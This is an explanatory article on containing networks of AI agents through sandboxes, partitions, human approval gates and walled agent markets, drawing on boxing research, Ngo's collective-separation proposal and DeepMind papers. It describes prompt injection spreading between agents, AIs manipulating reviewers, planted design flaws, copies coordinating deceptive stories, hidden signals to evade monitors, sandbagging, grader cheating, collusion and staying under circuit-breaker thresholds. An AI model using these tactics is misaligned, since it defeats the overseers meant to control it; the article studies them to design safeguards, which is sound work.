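# Isolating networked AI systems and requiring human approval before their outputs spread

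## What isolation and human sign-off mean for AI systems

Isolation and human sign-off are two ways to limit the harm an AI system can do outside the computer it runs on. Isolation restricts which other systems, files and people the AI can reach. Human sign-off holds back an output or action until a person approves it. Security engineers have long used both for ordinary software. They have become more pressing with the spread of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by, for example, running code, browsing or sending messages. Agents increasingly work in groups, and some researchers want to divide those groups into compartments and let nothing out of a compartment until a person has looked at it.

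### Agents and the channels between them

In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva write that AI agents are distinctive because they plan their own way to a goal and can interact with digital services, physical infrastructure and other agents for long periods without human intervention.

A small firm might give away a program for reading weather data and use three AI agents to keep it up to date. A research agent browses the web for changes in the data formats and writes up what it finds. A coding agent changes the program to match and runs the tests. A publishing agent uploads the new version to a public download site and announces it. The three form an agent network, a set of agents that can affect one another through messages or through shared files, memory or tools.

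Messages are the obvious channel between the agents, as when the research agent tells the coding agent that a format has changed. Other channels are easier to overlook. All three agents can open the folder that holds the research notes. They also keep a common memory file from week to week, so a mistake one agent records on Monday can still mislead another on Friday. The coding and publishing agents share a test server, and each may pick up whatever the other leaves there. Published content is also a channel, because the research agent browses the web and can come across the firm's own announcement a week later, looking like news from outside.

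### Partitions and human gates

The firm could partition this network, dividing its agents into groups that can communicate only through defined channels. Engineers typically build a partition out of sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox needs egress control, a rule on what may leave it and where it may go. The strictest common form is an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions. Something outside the model has to enforce the rule, because an instruction to stay off the internet doesn't block access if the agent malfunctions.

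A partition limits what the agents can reach. To control what leaves, the firm could also install a human gate, a point that an output or action cannot pass until a person approves it. The natural place for the gate is in front of the download site, where the program's maintainer would read each new version before its release.

Partitions and gates each do little without the other. Suppose a web page contains a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions, and the research agent copies this text into its notes. If the firm has a partition but no gate, the coding agent runs in a sandbox with no internet access. But the allowlist lets it send finished code to the publishing agent, because its work would otherwise be useless. A sabotaged program then goes out to the public through the approved route, without any rule being broken.

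If the firm has a gate but no partition, the maintainer reads every release, but the coding agent can also reach the internet and the customer database. It could send the database to a stranger without producing a release for her to read. Her evidence is also unreliable, because she judges a release partly by its logs and test results, and an agent that can write to the logs can change what she sees. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) requires that a programmer inspecting any secure container see the computation that actually took place, so the AI must have no direct control over logs or debugging information.

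Isolation is a matter of degree, depending on how many openings are left and how wide they are. A partition's permeability is how much events inside it can influence the outside, and vice versa. Babcock and colleagues warned that permeability tends to increase gradually, because developers make unplanned connections to get around technical problems.

Even a firm with both measures has gaps. A partition stops a fault from spreading, but the same fault can still arise on both sides at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many agents are likely to run on a few similar underlying models and so share their weaknesses. Human approval is only as reliable as the reviewer, who may pay less attention as the number of requests grows (approval fatigue) or accept the machine's suggestion without enough checking (automation bias).

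### Why anyone would accept the trouble

The case for the two measures starts with speed. As AI agents replace people in a network, Hammond and colleagues expect it to become larger, because software is easy to copy, and also faster and more densely connected. A fault can then spread to more places, and may do so before anyone reacts. The usual precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs responded to one another's trades and helped cause a 15-minute US stock market crash that cost about $1 trillion, by SIPRI's figure. One answer is a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when some measure crosses a threshold. AI companies already use circuit breakers that call in a person, but according to the SIPRI essay, such safeguards typically cover one company's models or agents and not interactions between agents from different companies.

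Malicious instructions can also spread through a network of AI agents. How far they spread depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent infects before someone cleans it up, when nearly all the others are still unaffected.

Errors can accumulate in a chain of AI systems even without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and after each rewrite tried to answer the questions from the new text. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, so little that an editor comparing it with the previous version might well have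 approved it. Both models are now old, and a current one would presumably lose less each time, but a chain of agents can run to far more than eight steps. This is a reason to put human approval where the reviewer can compare the end of the chain with the original source.

Agents together can also do things that none of them can do alone. At the weather firm, the research agent reads strangers' text and the publishing agent publishes, but neither has permission to do both. Connecting them creates a system that can publish a stranger's words under the firm's name, even though the firm never decided to build one. Hammond and colleagues also consider larger cases, in which a group of agents develops dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. Testing the agents one at a time would miss both kinds of case, and SIPRI researchers found in 2025 that no framework required, or even enabled,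 AI companies to test how their agents behave with other companies' agents.

Publication is hard to undo. The firm can delete a version from the download site within minutes of noticing a fault, but that doesn't remove the copies users have already installed, fix the software other developers have built on it, or reverse what agents elsewhere have done after reading the announcement. Checking a version before release delays it but can avoid a recall that may never reach everyone.

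Every restriction that makes the firm safer also makes its AI agents less useful, because they are useful only when their outputs reach the world. A research agent that cannot browse has little to report, and a publishing agent that waits three days for human approval leaves users with a program that cannot read the new data.

### Earlier work on confining a single AI

The same difficulty appears in older work on isolating a single AI, which is called containment, confinement or boxing. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of that work, describes the purpose as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between the AI and humans. The AI was a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could match people at most intellectual tasks and whose motives its makers did not yet understand.

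Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted a container mainly so that researchers could test whether an AGI is safe. The test itself could be dangerous, because a capable AGI might tamper with it or copy itself elsewhere. Their container had to block unintended communication channels, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It had to support tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong. It also had to stop experiments on the same hardware from passing information to one another, a small-scale version of isolating AI systems from each other. Disconnecting the computer from the internet would not have been enough, because that protects neither the test data nor the hardware.

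In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They proposed layering different kinds of mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container.

In the scheme set out in the 2017 guidelines, light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development. Heavy containment severely hinders the AI's performance or usefulness, for example by limiting its outputs to answers to a few multiple-choice questions. The guidelines predict that competing developers will not adopt heavy containment, because whoever did so would fall behind. A more ordinary danger is that a researcher who finds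 the container too awkward will break something essential to its security to get on with the work.

Human approval looked like a weak safeguard in this literature. In informal role-plays, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people acting as gatekeepers to let him out, even though they stood to lose money. Others have since repeated the result. A few role-plays between people are weak evidence about AI systems, but they suggest that a system under review might try to manipulate its reviewer. Babcock and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with anyone.

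In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated boxing, or confining an AI, as one of several kinds of "capability control", meaning limits on what an AI can do. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise his chapter as saying that an AI with no contact with the world would be useless, and that small contacts are hard to eliminate. The notes add that confinement may help only until someone less careful builds an unconfined AI, although a well-managed confined system might be almost as useful as an unconfined one. According to the later notes *Superintelligence 20*, Bostrom concludes that capability control is a short-term measure and that developers will eventually have to select the AI's motivations. The 2017 guidelines similarly present confinement as a tool for testing AIs while researchers work on giving them better values. On this view, confinement supplements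 alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human ones, but cannot replace it.

Agent networks differ from the single laboratory machine that earlier writers pictured, which its owners could keep disconnected until they trusted it. The weather firm's agents work on the internet from their first day.

### Classified networks as a precedent

Governments have had to solve a similar problem for secret information. They keep secret material on separate networks, but people working on those networks need data from outside, and some of what they produce has to come out. The Australian Signals Directorate (2022), which writes Australia's government security manual, gives the example of bringing publicly available data into an analysis system classified SECRET. Gateways manage such flows. Where at least one side is SECRET or TOP SECRET, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) refers organisations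 to additional rules on "cross domain solutions" in guidance updated in June.

Some of these links use a diode, a hardware device that passes data in one direction only. Route Fifty's trade-press article *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) compares it to a television remote control, which sends a signal to the set and receives nothing back. GCSB's *Diodes*, in New Zealand's government security manual, explains that this makes it hard for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get the information out. But a diode does not check the data it carries, which requires a separate device called a guard. If the weather firm could feed web pages to its research agent through a diode, the agent could leak nothing back along that path, but any prompt injection in the pages would still reach it.

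The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign all data leaving a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. The signature ties the approval to that exact data, so any later change can be detected. Staff who export data manually must validate the signature, search the text for keywords, and quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. They also log every transfer and verify the logs in full at least once a month.

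Under the guidelines, the trustworthy source can be a person or a system that the organisation's chief information security officer has verified and authorised. Other designs can require a person. For example, CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a guard that administrators can configure for "Reliable Human Review" by one or two reviewers.

The precedent applies only in part. A reviewer of classified exports mostly checks whether a document contains secrets, and protective markings and keywords help with that. The maintainer at the weather firm has to judge whether the code does what the coding agent reports, which a keyword list cannot determine. Even for classified exports, the easier case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2019) cautions that technology alone cannot solve every cross-domain problem and that organisations have to understand the human factors and business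 processes around it.

Four questions apply to any arrangement that isolates a system and requires human approval: what its designers separated from what, who approved what, what drawbacks the separation and waiting had, and whether anything got past the safeguards.

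## A proposal to split up a collective of AIs

Earlier work on confining a single AI faced a dilemma, because an AI needs contact with the world to be useful but could use any contact to escape. On 9 September 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a partial solution in "Safer sandboxing via collective separation", a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety discussion. He imagined a system made up of many AIs. Its owners would run the whole group only on problems that need little contact with the world, and would use small, separate parts of it for everything else.

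The post is part of a series, *Shaping safer goals*, in which Ngo describes all his proposals as speculative brainstorming. He reports no experiment, so any judgment about whether the separation would hold rests on argument. Some of the best arguments are in the post's comments.

### Trading capability against access

Ngo defined a "collective AGI" in his previous post, *AGIs as collectives*, as a group of many AIs, each generally intelligent by itself, that work together much as people do. He expected developers to end up with one even if they trained only a single AGI, because they would copy it to get more work done and connect the copies so that they could share what they learned. The group could then be far more capable than any member. Ngo points out that it took millions of humans building on one another's culture to take over the world from the chimpanzees, because no single human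 was clever enough to do it.

He hypothesizes that the tasks requiring the most intelligence also require the least interaction with the world. An AI could discover a scientific theory or make a major strategic decision inside a sandbox that lets out only brief text. A personal assistant or website administrator may need frequent internet access but gains much less from superhuman ability. If that is right, owners would lose little by giving each task either high capability or wide access, but never both.

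The trade requires a way to raise and lower intelligence, which is hard with a single neural network. Engineers can't remove parts of it without a lot of retraining. Cutting its thinking time or memory may make it worse at everything, since even routine jobs can involve long calculations. With a collective, engineers can run fewer members and narrow the channels between groups. Ngo thought people could secure even a member as intelligent as a hundred humans combined, as long as it could not communicate with the rest of the collective beforehand.

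Messages sent over a narrow channel may still be unreadable. A commenter on the earlier post pointed out that AIs with little bandwidth would compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it.

### The power plant

Ngo's example is the world's energy supply. The full collective works out the physics of more efficient power sources in near-total isolation. Separate groups drawn from it then use the physics to design new plants. These groups have closer contact with humans, because the work involves testing prototypes and judging whether designs are feasible. Still smaller groups oversee the plants day to day and must be able to intervene in real time. So permeability rises at each stage as the number of AIs falls. The argument depends on a small group being able to run one plant nearly as well as the whole collective would, and much more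 safely.

To form each group, the owners would copy the AIs that know about the subject, cut the copies off from the original collective, and perhaps train them further. Ngo expected there to be too little data on designing power plants for much extra training, so the design groups would have to rely on general intelligence, as human engineers do. Running a plant is a better-defined job, and there might be enough examples of it for further training.

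An AI that has to act within seconds cannot wait for a person to approve each action, so human approval is poorly suited to the daily running of a plant. It would have to come earlier, when the physics and the blueprints leave their partitions. Delay matters less at that stage, but the material is much harder to check.

### A flaw planned in advance

Copying creates a problem that Ngo himself raised. The full collective could design a plant with a hidden security flaw and share the blueprint with all its members before anyone separated them. A design group would later reproduce that blueprint when people asked for a plan, and the group running the plant would exploit the flaw. The groups would not need to communicate, because each copy would already have the plan.

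One remedy is to draw the small groups from an earlier version of the collective, saved before it had thought about flawed security systems. Ngo doubted that this would work if the collective had even read-only access to the internet, since the collective could then predict how people would use it and plan accordingly. He thought it more promising to give the full collective only abstract problems and withhold detailed information about human society from it. Small groups could work with real-world data, but their owners would shut them down before they could report back to the collective. Ngo guessed that this would not hurt performance much if the small groups learned fast and inherited the collective's general knowledge of how to solve problems.

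A collective denied information about people could still develop dangerous knowledge. AI design is also an abstract subject, as one commenter noted, so an isolated collective could work out how to build a much more powerful AI, and any copy could carry the result into the world. The restriction also conflicts with one of Ngo's examples, making major strategic decisions, because a collective that knows little about human society is poorly equipped to make them.

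Shutting a group down only stops it from sending anything back directly. A group with internet access could already have left text online for later groups to read. *Into the mist* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI, raised this possibility about Moltbook, a website where AI agents post. It compared such sites to a giant shared scratchpad that agents might use to influence "blank slate" agents arriving later. The full collective could avoid this influence by reading nothing from the web, but the next small group would still be exposed.

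Copies may not need a plan to coordinate. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a company suspects its AI of deception and locks the memory that half a million copies share. It then isolates saved versions from successive weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies all settle on the simplest story, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand, and contradict one another only when researchers press them for details. Real systems that are nearly identical could plausibly also give the same answer to the same question. If so, separation hinders elaborate coordination more than simple coordination. The scenario also includes a use for earlier versions that Ngo did not discuss, which is to compare their answers.

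### Enforcement through cloud rental

Ngo admitted that AGI seems unlikely to come into wide use without someone giving a full collective an insecure task or giving a single member unrestricted internet access. He proposed that the developer keep the source code confidential, which suits its commercial interests anyway, and rent out copies running in the cloud. Customers who asked for more of the collective would be allowed a narrower range of tasks. The full collective would take only batches of tasks with short outputs, while small groups would work under looser rules. If several developers had AGIs, they could agree to run them on the same cloud platform, or on similar ones, and apply the limits to everyone.

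This arrangement gives the decision to the provider instead of the customer, who often has the most to gain from relaxing the limits. But it works only while nobody else has a copy of the model. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a thief obtains them, anyone can run as many copies together as their hardware allows. The provider would also have to notice when customers pooled the small groups of copies they had rented.

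### Hidden content, friendly handlers and competitors

One commenter imagined a trusted person checking everything an AI writes before publication. The text might still carry content that the checker cannot see and that someone else later finds. The commenter thought that a single one-megabyte transfer from a malicious superhuman AI to the internet would probably end badly, even if well-meaning people had checked it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) presents a formal model in which an observer sorts what it observes into groups and sees no differences within a group. In this model, a second reviewer helps only by drawing distinctions that the first one missed.

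Ngo's limit on output is a fair reply for the full collective. A megabyte is about a million characters of plain text, so a 200-word answer is roughly a thousandth of that, and hidden content could take up only part of it. The limit helps much less with the design groups, because nobody can build a power plant from a short summary, and complete plans could easily run to many megabytes. The reviewers of the blueprints would therefore have the most material to check, and the blueprints are also where Ngo's planted flaw would be.

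Another commenter doubted that people could safely work with even one separated member. The commenter imagined an AI more capable than a dream team of a hundred people, including scientists, political strategists and public speakers, and asked what would happen if it had to design and build a power plant. The commenter gave a 98% chance that it would build a rapport with its human colleagues, an 80% chance that it would talk its handlers into giving it more power or freedom, and a 30% chance that it would escape, creating more copies of itself somewhere. These are one person's guesses about a hypothetical AI, but they point to a gap in the scheme, which stops an AI from talking to other AIs but still lets it talk to people, as in the gatekeeper role-plays.

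Cloud rental is a partial defence, because a plant manager whom the AI has persuaded cannot lift the provider's limits. But the manager can still give the AI more control over the plant or ask the provider for a larger share of the collective.

The provider may have its own reasons to agree. One commenter argued that providers will always have a short-sighted incentive to turn the AIs' intelligence up a little to beat the competition. The AIs would also have a reason to act less capable than they are if that made people turn it up. A comment on another post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, similarly argues that the competitor that gives its AI access to more complete and up-to-date data is likely to win.

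In the scenario *AI 2027*, the company replaces its suspect model with one that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old one, and the company loses its lead over a Chinese rival. Ngo's shared platform depends on competitors choosing to coordinate, and he did not explain why they would. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a much larger agreement. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US and China make a verified deal in the team's 2026 scenario that delays superintelligence until 2040.

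These objections are less damaging because Ngo proposed separation as an additional layer of security, which he thought had a reasonable chance of making a difference. He wrote that he hoped for much more reliable ways to make AGI aligned. Later that month, *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) treated constrained deployment as one of several influences on whether people keep control, along with the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, and political and economic coordination.

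How useful an imperfect layer of security is depends on how much harm one breach could do. A commenter observed that in ordinary computer security, attackers and defenders are fairly evenly matched and systems get broken "sometimes but not always". Banks can tolerate that, but the same rate of breaches would be very dangerous if a single escape could be catastrophic.

### The hypothesis and the agents of 2026

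Ngo's hypothesis fits some kinds of work much better than others. The comment on AI boxing gives three examples. An AI doing theoretical mathematics needs no facts about the world, one trying to cure cancer needs a lot of physics, chemistry and biology, and one trying to win a war or an election needs to know how human society works. All three can demand high intelligence, but only mathematics clearly requires little contact. Cancer research is in between, since people could load the data into a sandbox and run the experiments themselves, though this would be slower.

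Coding agents are a harder case for the hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting their rise and quick takeover in early 2026. Difficult programming benefits from the most capable models, but an agent doing it for a company also needs access to the company's code, test servers and outside software, and often to the systems where the program will run. At the weather firm, a more capable coding agent would need as much access as the current one. For any step where the firm withheld access, an employee would have to do the work, and much of the agent's speed would be lost. The most valuable work therefore often requires the combination of capability and access that Ngo wanted to avoid.

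Partitions can still help with such work, but they make agents less useful, by an amount that researchers have begun to estimate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) cite an incident that year in which OpenAI agents communicated through shared channels and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They simulated networks in which an agent that encounters sensitive data is treated as sensitive from then on, so security rules may block its later actions. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls (uses of a program or service) that this affected.

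Longer tasks widened the gap between most network layouts and an ideal one. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls affected was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than in the ideal layout. Sparse networks generally did worse than dense ones because messages had to pass through intermediaries, which then became sensitive too. Ngo's plan to narrow the channels between groups could therefore backfire if information still has to get through and takes a longer route.

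Adding agents reduced the loss but created many more links to monitor. A fully connected network has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, which resembles Ngo's idea of giving access only to small groups. No layout eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that networks also need a way to clear information for wider use, which a human gate could provide. The simulation involved no language models, so it estimates how much work the rules might block, not how many real tasks would fail.

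Some newer designs withhold particular data instead of all knowledge of society. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a control in which agents work with placeholders, and a trusted program replaces these with the real data after checking that the agents may output it. A capable agent could then prepare a bank transfer without seeing the account number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent does not plan its work from outside text. These measures address leaks and prompt injection but would do little about a plan that every copy already has.

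Others have separated agents so that they can check one another. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, another compares it with the sources, and a third, which the software blocks from opening the sources, judges the argument. Over 474 tasks, the source-checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. Given an impossible assignment, the system moved over five rounds from trying to fabricate an answer towards refusing and proposing alternatives. Waites presents these results as observations, not as a controlled experiment, and there was no undivided group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the separation contributed. All the agents came from one model family, Claude 4.5, so the writer and its checkers may have shared blind spots.

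## A proposal for walled markets of AI agents

Ngo looked for a safe way to split up one powerful collective. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since considered agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another. They worry that such agents could become a powerful collective without anyone planning it, and they propose walled markets as a remedy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues described these markets in *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025). *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the safeguards in detail. Neither paper reports an experiment.

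### General ability without a general agent

The December paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability will first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. Most safety research assumes instead that the first AGI will be a single system. In a group, an agent that plans well but cannot run code can hire one that can. A third agent may have access to a medical database, and a fourth may control a company's bank account. Together they might manage almost any job a person can do at a computer.

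As at the weather firm, testing each agent alone would miss this, and the connections between agents change whenever one finds a new supplier. Agents that behave well alone may also not do so in a group. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents in a market divided up the goods or competed less while pursuing the goals they had been given, though nobody had told them to collude. At DeepMind itself, a way of cheating an automatic grader spread through a group of 100 maths agents in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

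Standard tests do not help much yet. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) treat the ability to work together as separate from skill at individual tasks. Imas adds that most benchmarks do not track the ability to work together. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also think that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. Both essays come from DeepMind's own institute, so they are not independent support.

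The hypothesis is a forecast that could fail if single models become good at everything, because agents would then have less need to hire one another for their skills. Their owners would still give them different data, money and permissions, and the December paper counts this kind of access as part of the patchwork. It also argues that the safeguards would be useful even if a single AGI came first, because several AGIs might then have to deal with one another.

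### Walls with openings

The December design would separate an economy-scale market of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Gateways would vet incoming data, and a person would verify outputs before they affect any real system.

Tomašev and colleagues classify such markets by how permeable they are and by whether someone designed them or they emerged as people adopted agents. They think current trends lead to one extreme, a market with no walls that nobody designed, in which AI agents take part in the ordinary economy.

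Full insulation would protect against leaks and outside manipulation, but it would make the market unrealistic as a test. Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", although they suggest that high-risk sectors might require agents to pass tests in a sealed market first. For regular operation they favour partial insulation, in which designers would define every channel in advance, monitor it and put a gate on it.

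Money is one of those channels. The September paper suggests that agents could trade in their own currency, so that a crash like the one in 2010 could reach people's savings only through a currency exchange, which people could oversee. This would help less if a large part of all economic activity ran through the market. A failure inside would then hurt people outside even if nothing leaked, because firms would suddenly lose services they relied on.

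### One request across a boundary

The December paper divides the market inside the outer wall into nested sub-markets, each with its own restrictions. Each agent also runs in its own sandbox. Neither paper follows a request through all these layers. As an example, suppose the weather firm's coding agent works in a sub-market for running code and needs ten years of rainfall records, which another company's agent sells in a sub-market for data.

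The request first has to pass safety checks in the coding agent's own sandbox. A firewall then stops the agent from contacting the seller directly and sends the request to a monitored gateway between the two sub-markets. The gateway looks up the agent's identity (a cryptographic key that links it to its legal owner, the weather firm) and the role the firm registered for it. This role might allow the agent to buy rainfall records but not customers' addresses. The market records the request in a log designed to reveal any later tampering.

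If the request is allowed, the seller's agent sends the records, and a filter checks them for prompt injections. An automatic contract withholds payment until a separate AI judge confirms that the records match the order. The coding agent can then finish the new version of the weather program. The first person involved is the maintainer, who either approves the program or sends it back when it is about to leave the market for the public download site.

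Now suppose the coding agent malfunctions and sends thousands of requests a minute. A circuit breaker that monitors transaction rates would first raise the agent's fees or limit how often it can call other agents. If the agent went on to take over a large share of the computing power, the market could quarantine it and cap its resources. The last step is to pause all non-essential activity in the market, which is still much narrower than disconnecting AI systems across a society. Each halt triggers an analysis, and trading resumes once someone has classified the fault and, if necessary, contained it. Stopping the coding agent alone may not be enough, because it may have delegated work to other agents. The December paper therefore proposes that the market track every subtask, so that overseers can stop those too.

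The gateway can check who is requesting what, but it cannot easily determine why. Fifty agents could each make a request that is harmless by itself, such as one for rainfall records, while all serving a project that nobody had approved. To catch this, the December paper proposes monitoring the network as a whole for clusters of agents that become closely connected, accumulate resources and suddenly start solving harder problems.

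Tomašev and colleagues see such a market as easier to oversee than a single AGI, because overseers can watch agents trade, while a single AGI's reasoning is hard to inspect. But overseers also have to understand the trades, and Pierucci and colleagues point out that agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions that look innocent to a monitor.

### The difficulties the proposal admits

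The "leakage problem" in the December paper is the old dilemma of confinement on the scale of a market. Every channel through which the market does something useful can also let a dangerous capability out or a failure spread. Even a channel that looks one-way can leak. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web but posted thousands of messages on a German wiki. The December paper offers no formula for choosing which channels to open, but it recommends building and comparing several designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

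Human verification may also fail, because a highly capable system could try to manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with more outputs than they can check. If a market sent out 10,000 outputs an hour and each took five minutes to check, more than 800 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

The September paper describes an arrangement that would need far fewer people. Automated overseers watch all the activity and flag anomalies. A second automated layer can freeze accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence, and human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. If one output in a hundred reached a person, the same market would need about eight reviewers at a time. But the other ninety-nine would go out without human approval, and no human reviewer would see a harmful output that the automated overseers missed. The two arrangements therefore offer quite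 different protection, and the need for reviewers would probably push any market busy enough to be worth building towards the September version.

Competition can also discourage safety checks. These take computing power and time, so a careful agent may cost more and respond more slowly than a careless one. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they will tend to choose the cheaper one. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares this to a fleet of a hundred fishing boats warned about whales. If ninety turn back while ten carry on and bring home the catch, fewer may turn back next time.

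The December paper proposes safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. It concedes that this is hard to get right because the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later framework for agent economies, takes up the patchwork hypothesis and acknowledges the same gap in its own design, since its rules against monopoly don't stop careful agents from losing business to careless ones. A market operator could require the same checks of every agent inside, but the careless agents would then compete from outside the wall, where the operator has no authority.

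Agents may also evade fixed limits. The December paper predicts that advanced agents will stay just below whatever level triggers a circuit breaker, for example by spacing out their transactions. It proposes keeping some triggers secret and changing them, much as financial auditors do not announce everything they will check. The drawback is that honest participants cannot know in advance what might get them frozen.

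### What simulated markets have found

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested some of these rules in simulated markets of five to ten agents, most of which followed fixed scripts. They measured welfare (roughly the total value of the trading) and "toxicity" (the average estimated probability that an accepted deal was harmful).

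In the main result, a market with strict rules had 40.2% less welfare than one with no rules, and the same toxicity of 0.300. But the strict market also had two extra agents, one opportunistic and one hostile, and different payoffs for good and bad deals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The strict rules may well have done some good by keeping toxicity from rising despite the worse participants.

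In more informative runs, Aiersilan and Savitt changed only the circuit breaker, which temporarily froze an agent once its toxicity passed a threshold. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, presumably because agents hardly ever reached either. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 but also cut welfare by 26%. At 0.20, welfare was 74% lower than with the loosest setting, and toxicity was slightly higher, at 0.335. That threshold is below the toxicity of an average deal in this market, so the breaker was probably freezing ordinary traders. A breaker can therefore help, but only within a fairly narrow range of thresholds, which an operator would have to find for each market.

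The results for charges were worse. DeepMind's December paper proposes making agents pay for the harm they cause to others. For instance, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text 95% redundant with its existing contents, because this makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. In the simulation, making agents bear the full cost of expected harm took welfare from +262 to -67 and left toxicity at 0.315. This is unsurprising because the simulated agents follow a script and cannot respond to a price. In a companion experiment where the market adjusted its standard for accepting deals, toxicity fell by 34%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how agents that can learn would react to such fees.

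Aiersilan and Savitt also included agents written to stay just under the limits, a behavior the December paper predicts. That market had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, but it had a toxicity of 0.353 and failed the safety criteria in every run. In another scenario, hostile agents exploited the market early, and the safeguards eventually stopped all trade, which contained the harm but also shut out the honest agents.

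None of this tested the outer wall, because the simulated market had no real economy outside it. It didn't test a human gate either. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market, found that some AI models were much easier to manipulate than others, and it left human involvement for future work. Researchers have since built other test markets, such as *Diagon* (2026), where agents sell their labour.

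Better evidence supports putting rules outside the agents. Pierucci and colleagues present their work as an answer to DeepMind's call for governance of agent networks. They propose a "governance graph", a formal record of who may do what, what others can observe and which actions carry penalties. A companion study applied it to pricing agents that might collude against customers. According to Aiersilan and Savitt, enforcing the rules this way reduced collusion substantially more than only writing them into the agents' instructions.

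### Who would run it, and why agents would stay

Someone has to keep the register of agents, operate the gateways and decide when to halt trading. The December paper warns that whoever holds these powers becomes a target. Powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could take control of the overseer, then disable the safeguards or turn them against others. The paper suggests having several independent overseers, as well as licensed private auditors and insurers that compete to certify agents.

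Spreading control across a blockchain, a shared record that no single party runs, would make it harder for any one party to seize control. Tomašev and colleagues discuss blockchains for identity, credit and payment. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a decentralised system has no operator who can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent transaction. Software can still enforce spending caps and automatic circuit breakers. The human experts at the top of DeepMind's oversight system could do much less, because the payment would be final by the time a case reached them.

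The September paper gives two reasons for agents to stay in the market. The market could offer better infrastructure than the outside, with verified identities and records that make it safer to deal with strangers. Governments could also outlaw dealing with unregistered agents. The first reason is plausible for expensive or risky transactions, but a firm that only wants a cheap translation may not care. The second depends on enforcement, and a ban in one country could send business to another. The December paper calls for international agreements to prevent such safe havens.

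Some safeguards could drive agents away. DeepMind's December paper proposes that agents put down a deposit before high-stakes work and forfeit it if they prove malicious or negligent. *AgentCity* (2026), which describes a prototype with a similar requirement, acknowledges that only well-funded operators could rationally take its high-risk jobs. A small firm like the weather company might find it easier to trade outside the market.

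Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single company can set the permeability, because it depends on what everyone does. A company that keeps its own agents inside the wall accepts the disadvantages of doing so, but a crash caused by its competitors' agents can still affect it. Ngo's shared cloud platform had the same weakness.

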